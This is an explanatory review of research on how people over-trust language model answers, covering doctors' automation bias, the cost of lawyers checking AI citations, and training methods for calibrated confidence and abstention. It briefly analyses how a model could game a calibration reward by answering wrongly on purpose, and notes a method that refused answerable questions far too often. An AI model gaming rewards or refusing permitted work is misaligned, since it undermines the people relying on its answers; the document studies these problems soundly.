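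Most people judge an answer by how it reads and never ask for a confidence figure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people judge answers this way. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its token probabilities.

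The table compares the sensitivity of the two, or how well each separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers were a fairly useful sign of which answers might be wrong, but their explanations did not include this information. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study found no evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did any better.

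In a second experiment, the models had to write explanations stating that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", each in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for a long explanation, 34 for a short one and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers' confidence fell when the model expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them. Their sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Length may have a similar effect on readers of legal research tools, which gave answers hundreds of words long in the Stanford test.

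Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence $p$. They used two cut-offs, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

With matched wording, readers' confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses from the second experiment whose wording happened to fit the rule; they didn't build a system that chose its wording.

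The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, even with matched wording. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they accepted its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning mainly helps people who can look up the answer.

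The models are old and the questions had one short answer each, so the result may not carry over to a legal memo with twenty claims. One "I am somewhat sure" at the top of such a memo wouldn't tell the reader which claim to look up. (Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences contributes to the problem, since people prefer longer and more detailed explanations.)

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

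Doctors know far more about their subject than those participants did, but wrong advice still affects them. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six fictional cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

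| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of an error because they cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors who received flawed advice got the first diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That figure also includes doctors who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

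The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points don't show how much worse wrong advice is than none. The doctors with flawed recommendations may have scored lower partly because they didn't get good advice in three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made their accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI advice.

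Experience only partly protects doctors from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced readers went from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were categories rather than fluent prose, so the effect doesn't depend on persuasive writing.

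Blanket advice to trust AI less could backfire, because the doctors in the NOHARM study already ignored too many good recommendations. They need help telling good recommendations from bad ones, a distinction that readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also found hard to make.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a successor to the Pakistani trial, tested one way to provide it. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-colored accuracy rating that the researchers had derived from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

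The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the effect. The traffic light may also be less useful in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

### What checking costs

The review that describes the study of 223 health professionals also notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. In law, Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that checking takes so much time that AI often saves none. He reasons that lawyers' professional duties require them to check everything a model produces, because models have no built-in connection to the facts and nobody can see how they reach an answer. The tool's net value is then the time it saves minus the time spent checking, and he expects checking time to grow with the time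 saved. He calls this a hypothesis in a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example in which an AI tool does legal research that would otherwise take ten hours and returns 25 citations. Checking that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, at about 19 minutes per citation.

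A fuller example has to include the cost of an error. Suppose a brief takes ten hours by hand or two hours with AI, and has 25 citations. The lawyer needs 15 minutes to check one properly. Of the AI's citations, 2% are seriously wrong, and filing a brief with at least one such error costs the equivalent of 40 hours' work on average, counting lost fees, sanctions and damage to the lawyer's reputation. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare strategies. If the lawyer checks $m$ of the $n$ citations and catches every error among those, the expected total cost in hours is

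$$T = d + mt + K\left[1-(1-q)^{\,n-m}\right]$$

where $d$ is the drafting time, $t$ the time per check, $K$ the cost of filing a serious error and $q$ the error rate among the unchecked citations.

| Strategy | Hours of work | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| AI draft, check nothing | 2.0 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| AI draft, check all 25 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
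| AI draft, check ten at random | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| AI draft, check the ten riskiest, which contain 90% of the errors | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

Checking everything uses up most of the eight hours saved, much as Yuvaraj predicts. If each check took 20 minutes, the lawyer would have done better to write the brief without AI. At five minutes each, roughly what the postgraduates in the *HalluHard* study needed per claim, checking would take about four hours and AI would clearly be worthwhile. Whether the paradox holds depends heavily on how long each check takes, which Yuvaraj doesn't measure.

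The lawyer in the example should check the citations, because checking nothing takes the most time once errors are counted. But that calculation uses the true error rate, which a lawyer has to guess. Someone who believes that only one citation in a thousand is wrong would expect errors to take up about one hour, for a total of three, and would see little point in spending more than six hours on checks. With these numbers, skipping the checks would seem to save time to anyone who puts the error rate below about 0.7%. Confident prose and a run of good answers can easily lead a reader to an estimate that low.

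The little evidence on how readers actually behave fits this explanation. The paper on Indian law also surveyed 380 law students, and those who reported finding fabricated citations also reported checking more often. The survey can't show whether finding fabrications led them to check more, because students who check more are also more likely to find fabrications. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal advice. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking several models. Most didn't mention checking, though some of those people may have done it.

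*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions have made it too expensive not to. Sanctions should have that effect on a lawyer who knows the error rate, but the paper overstates what they have achieved, given the hundreds of American lawyers in Charlotin's database and the one in *Farris* who spent six hours on a draft without opening its sources.

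Unchecked citations also make work for other people. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer filed fabricated citations. A California appeals court refused to make the lawyer pay the other side, which hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently noticed them only after the court did. Lawyers therefore have a reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own.

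### Cheaper checks and better-aimed ones

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's point of view, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long anything takes. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also points out that people make mistakes. The example above favors writing by hand because it assumes that a brief written that way contains no errors.

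A lawyer who replied to the critique thought that checking AI output was a different kind of work. Someone who finds a case in a textbook or a citator knows that it exists, whereas it can take a long time to be sure that an invented case doesn't exist. He also pointed out that checking includes looking for what the AI has left out.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes legal work faster. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomized trial in which law students did six tasks with a legal research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with the research tool and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. With a 115% gain, a ten-hour job would take under five hours. But the students did not risk court sanctions for false citations, so they may have checked less than a lawyer with a client would have to.

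Software could also do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automatic checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. The best reached an F1 score of 68.8%, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its warnings that were right. If it caught 68.8% of the errors in the example and the lawyer read only the flagged citations, the brief would still have a 14% chance of containing a serious error. All the systems did worst on citations that misrepresent what a case says, which are the kind most likely to affect the outcome.

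A more promising use for such tools is to sort citations by risk. *Is this Citation on Point?* concludes that they can reduce review time if they clearly separate easy cases from those where somebody has to read the opinion. In the last two rows of the table, checking ten citations is the best strategy if those ten contain nearly all the errors, but worse than writing by hand if the lawyer picks them at random. A model's stated confidence could help the lawyer choose which citations to check, but only if it is much lower for wrong citations than for right ones.

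Even with good sorting, the numbers above imply that checking all 25 citations is better than checking only the ten riskiest once a serious error would do more harm than losing about 77 hours' work. An error in an appeal against a prison sentence would surely do more harm than that. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for the most important work and weaker for, say, an internal memo that a colleague will review.

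Lawyers also need to know where a particular tool tends to fail so they can decide what to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, permits less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Lawyers rarely have such tests for the task at hand. A tool that quotes accurately may still overstate what a case decided, so a firm would have to test its quotations and its descriptions of rulings separately. The firm would also have to repeat the tests, because a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same.

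## Training models to report calibrated confidence in retrieved answers

Developers can train a model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong, but this is harder with retrieval because the right level of confidence also depends on the retrieved passages. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how unhelpful and false passages affect the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to judge the passages before giving a confidence figure.

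### What extra passages do to confidence

The researchers gave each model a question, a passage containing the answer, and two more passages written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of two of the models, averaged over four sets of questions and three positions of the true passage.

| Added to the true passage | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
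|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Two on the right subject, without the answer | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Two on unrelated subjects | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Two supporting a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.49 |

False passages did the most damage because the models gave many more wrong answers than with the true passage alone, while stating about the same confidence. Unhelpful passages, which contained nothing relevant to the answer, raised average confidence. More text seems to make a model more confident, whatever the text contains.

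Confidence was least useful when every passage supported a wrong answer. In that case, Llama's ECE rose to 0.78 and its sensitivity fell to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Its wrong answers therefore tended to come with higher confidence than its right ones.

The models were also badly calibrated when given passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, with average ECE ranging from 0.41 to 0.58. Their average ECE was even higher without any documents, the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found. Whether retrieval widens the gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the model and the questions.

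### Three rules and two thousand examples

Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for how a model should treat its passages:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from recall, with the confidence it would have had without documents.
- If some passages are irrelevant, the answer and the confidence should be the same as if they weren't there.
- If no passage helps, the model should again answer from recall.

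To teach the rules, the researchers built training examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question came with three passages. Some questions had the true passage and at least one that contradicted it, some had the true passage and unhelpful ones, and the rest had only unhelpful ones.

Each model wrote 16 responses per question. In each response it had to label every passage, decide whether the group pointed to one answer, apply the matching rule, and then give its answer and confidence. Software discarded most of the responses. For Llama, the numbers fell as follows:

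| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| All responses | 96,000 |
| Answer, confidence and labels are readable | 78,200 |
| Labels for the passages are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning applies a rule | 28,790 |
| Best response to each question, by Brier score | 4,895 |
| Questions that all four models have in common | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of each kind of passage group | 1,945 |

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own surviving responses, which means that they trained it further to produce text like them.

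Choosing the best response by Brier score can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 16 attempts. Its confidence should be 50%, but the filter selects the response whose confidence best matched its outcome, which could easily be a correct answer given with 100% confidence. The model then learns to be certain about a question it gets right half the time. This may be one reason the trained models were still overconfident.

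### What the training achieved

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.75 | about −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 | +1.7 |

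Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.109 on average, which the paper reports as an improvement of 10.9%. It also reports an "out-of-domain" improvement of 8.0%, but that test differed only in giving the models five passages instead of three. The test with passages from real searches better shows whether the training carries over, since the training passages were largely artificial. In that test, average ECE fell by 0.146 with one search method and 0.191 with another. The questions were still short and factual, so the result may not hold for legal or medical research.

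About half of the improvement required no training. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered average ECE from 0.41 to 0.35, compared with 0.30 after training. Fine-tuning on the answers and confidence figures without the reasoning brought no average improvement, so the models apparently had to learn how to assess the passages rather than just which numbers to state.

In one example, Llama had to name the home planet of the alien father of Maggie, the baby in *The Simpsons*. The true passage named Rigel VII, and two false ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama identified the conflict, chose Omicron Persei 8 and stated 80% confidence. After training, it stated 10%. The lower figure is a useful warning, but telling readers that the sources named three different planets would inform them more.

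The rule about contradictions could also do harm in professional research. If a search finds both an overruled case and the decision that overruled it, a lawyer needs the newer one. A model that followed the rule would set both aside and answer from training data that may predate the newer decision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recall can be out of date and that one of the conflicting passages may be right. They defend the rule as a cautious way to set confidence and don't present it as the best way to find the answer.

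### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem with NOVA's filter because the model learns from its failures as well as its successes. The model tries many questions, receives a numerical reward for each response, and becomes more likely to produce responses that earned high rewards. The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

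Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ as well and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

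If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability always gives the highest average reward. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. The other term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer for the sake of better calibration.

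That danger is real with other rewards. If the model received only the Brier penalty, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0%. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always help. With the logarithmic score, another common penalty, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This expected reward is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. A model would therefore earn more on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose than by giving its best answer. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

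The reward doesn't train the model to abstain, though. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected reward if the model reports its confidence honestly, so guessing is always better for the model than abstaining. The reader then has to decide which confidence figures are too low to act on.

### Results of the calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn to recognize missing evidence. After answering, it wrote an analysis of what could be wrong and then stated its confidence. The table compares this training with training on the usual reward, on HotpotQA and on six other tests of facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

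| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures in the middle row imply that the model trained only for correctness stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, and a model with that accuracy that always states 100% confidence would have an ECE of exactly 0.37. The trained model's sensitivity was 0.50, so its confidence did not help identify its errors.

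This comparison comes close to directly testing whether scoring causes overconfidence. The result supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewards matter, although it concerns stated confidence rather than how often a model abstains. The base model was already overconfident, so the reward for correctness didn't create the problem.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA even without the analysis. Asking the other model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

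The HotpotQA result is better than a user should expect in practice, because the test questions resembled the training questions and always came with both paragraphs needed to answer them. On unfamiliar tests, the ECE was seven times as high. When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, it sometimes gave different answers whose confidence figures added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

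In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, the Brier penalty cut ECE from around 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.28. But it lowered accuracy in mathematics by 0.6 to 7.4 points compared with the ordinary reward, depending on the model.

Their own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalizes any difference between this confidence and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The method reduced ECE on unfamiliar questions to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered some or most of the lost accuracy, depending on the model.

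With the extra penalties, stating the true probability no longer earns the highest reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. The size of this understatement depends on the weights. It helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would make one that was already well calibrated too cautious.

### Predicting which document will help

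Jang and colleagues' system, CalibRAG, gets its confidence estimates from a separate predictor instead of the answering model. Before the model writes anything, the predictor estimates how likely a reader is to reach the right answer with a given document. CalibRAG can therefore use these estimates to choose the document as well as to report confidence.

The researchers made the training data by simulation. For each question from three public collections, they retrieved 20 documents and had Llama-3.1-8B write guidance based on one document at a time. Another copy of Llama stood in for the reader and answered the question ten times using that guidance. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and the share of correct ones became the target for the predictor. About 21,000 such examples were enough to train it.

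With a new question, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves 20 documents.
2. The predictor gives each one a probability, and the system selects the document with the highest.
3. If even that probability is below 50%, the system rewrites the search query and tries again.
4. The model writes its guidance from the selected document, and the reader sees the guidance together with the probability.

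Jang and colleagues compared it on HotpotQA with two ordinary methods of reordering search results:

| Method of choosing the document | Accuracy | ECE | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that scores relevance | 35.0% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 ranks the documents | 38.5% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.11 | 0.72 |

The improvement in accuracy is more informative than the improvement in ECE, because the researchers treated the other methods' relevance scores as confidence, and those scores weren't designed to be probabilities. CalibRAG also did better than four methods for training a model to judge its own answers. This held on three sets of medical questions too, even though CalibRAG was trained only on general questions and used a medical search model that wasn't used in its training.

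The low ECE is a good result because picking the highest of 20 predictions tends to favor overestimates. But the answers were still wrong more than half the time. The simulated reader is another weakness, since the predictor learned how Llama responds to guidance, and a doctor who recognizes a mistake or a patient who misreads a sentence may respond differently.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

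A low confidence figure still leaves the reader with an answer that may be wrong. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train the model to withhold such answers. They sort questions by whether the model can usually answer without documents and whether the retrieved documents contain the answer, and then decide what the model should do:

| Model can answer unaided | Documents contain the answer | Preferred response |
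|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer |
| Yes | No | The correct answer, from recall |
| No | Yes | The correct answer, from the documents |
| No | No | "I don't know" |

Training then makes the preferred response more likely than a rejected one. In the last case, even the correct answer is rejected, so that the model doesn't learn to guess. In the other three, "I don't know" is one of the rejected responses, so that the model doesn't abstain too readily.

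The model also learns to identify which of the four cases it is in. It does this twice, once with the documents and once without, using two small classifiers attached to it. Each classifier produces an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the four cases, which the method converts into beliefs $b_k$ and a remaining uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{4}{S}, \qquad S = 4 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} e_k$$

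With no evidence, $u$ is 1. If the evidence adds up to 12, $S$ is 16 and $u$ falls to 0.25. An ordinary classifier that gives each case a 25% chance may have either no information or strong but evenly balanced evidence. Here $u$ distinguishes the two situations, because it stays high only when information is lacking.

Next, the method adds up each classifier's belief that the documents contain the answer ($m^{+}$) and that they don't ($m^{-}$), and computes how much the classifiers conflict:

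$$\kappa = m^{+}_{\text{without}}\, m^{-}_{\text{with}} + m^{-}_{\text{without}}\, m^{+}_{\text{with}}$$

Suppose the classifier without documents assigns 0.7 to "contain" and 0.1 to "don't contain", and the classifier with documents assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. The conflict is then $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.57$. Training gives such examples extra weight, provided the classifier with documents is fairly certain.

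The term "conflict" is a little misleading, because neither classifier compares the fact the model recalls with the fact in the document. Their outputs can differ only on which of the four cases applies, and one classifier has to predict what the documents contain without access to them.

Shin and colleagues tested two models on three sets of factual questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The closest competitor to their method was Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that also trains models to abstain but gives every example the same weight.

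| Model and method | Attempted answers that were right | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Divide-Then-Align | 41% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Divide-Then-Align | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ERA | 68% | 76% | 51% |

(The paper also compares simpler methods, but some of their published precision figures are impossible under its own definitions, so the table leaves them out.)

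ERA gave a higher share of right answers with both models. It was also tested on questions about news events from 2010 to 2025, some with altered articles as evidence. There, its score for answering was roughly double the competitor's, because the competitor refused far too often. But Qwen still answered 59% of the questions for which neither its recall nor the documents had the answer. In about half the cases where Llama said "I don't know", the answer was available.

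### Checking the answer from outside

All of these methods improve the confidence a model reports or its decision about whether to answer. An outside check instead compares the finished answer with the sources. Reference checkers such as CiteAudit catch invented references, but checking whether a source supports a claim requires comparing the claim with the source's text.

In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer research institute and Volkswagen combine a filter for retrieved passages with a check of the answer. They use questions with known source documents to find the relevance score that 90% of the correct passages exceed. The system drops every passage below that score.

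This method, called conformal prediction, provides a statistical guarantee that about 90% of correct passages will pass the filter. This doesn't mean that 90% of the passages that pass are correct, although the paper describes the guarantee both ways. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the filter and the search finds the correct passages.

In two sets of financial questions, the search found a passage above the cut-off for only 61% and 76% of questions. Filtering made the answers worse, and the share that a GPT-3.5 judge rated as consistent fell from 65% to 50% on one set and from 60% to 50% on the other. On a set of expert-written questions where the search worked well, that share rose from 53% to 60%. Before deploying such a filter, a company can measure the share of questions for which the search finds a passage above the cut-off, and shouldn't use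 the filter if that share is well below 90%.

To check the answer, the researchers use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next token. If the model gives little weight to the passages and a lot to what it has just written, the answer may be made up. The researchers train a simple classifier on these weights to predict whether GPT-3.5 would label the answer consistent. Its best reported result is a sensitivity of 77%, which probably means that a consistent answer got the higher score in 77% of pairs, not that the classifier detected 77% of errors. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

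A check like the one in SourceCheckup works without that access and shows which statement failed. The attention classifier's score and the trained confidence figures each cover the whole answer. Even if a perfectly calibrated model reported 90% confidence in each of twenty claims in a memo, about two would be wrong, and a lawyer would have to check all twenty to find them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single figure can't capture errors in long texts, and their tests cover only short answers.

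Support checks can find unsupported sentences, but they can't detect when the source itself is wrong. Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* for an abandoned standard on abortion, and that citation would have passed both an existence check and a support check.

Training a model to report calibrated confidence may not help when every retrieved passage supports the same wrong answer. NOVA teaches models to lower their confidence when passages disagree, but none of its training groups consisted of passages that all supported the same wrong answer. ERA counts documents as containing the answer if they contain the reference answer, which nobody has for a new question. If every document a search returns repeats an outdated rule, there is no disagreement to lower the model's confidence, and it may state the rule with high confidence.

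The people who would benefit from these methods also mostly cannot use them. Fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, so only the companies that own the leading commercial models can train them this way. All the experiments used small open models, and Liu and colleagues excluded larger ones mainly because of the cost. A law firm or hospital can put NOVA's rules in a prompt or run its own support checks, but it has to test whether they work on its own questions.
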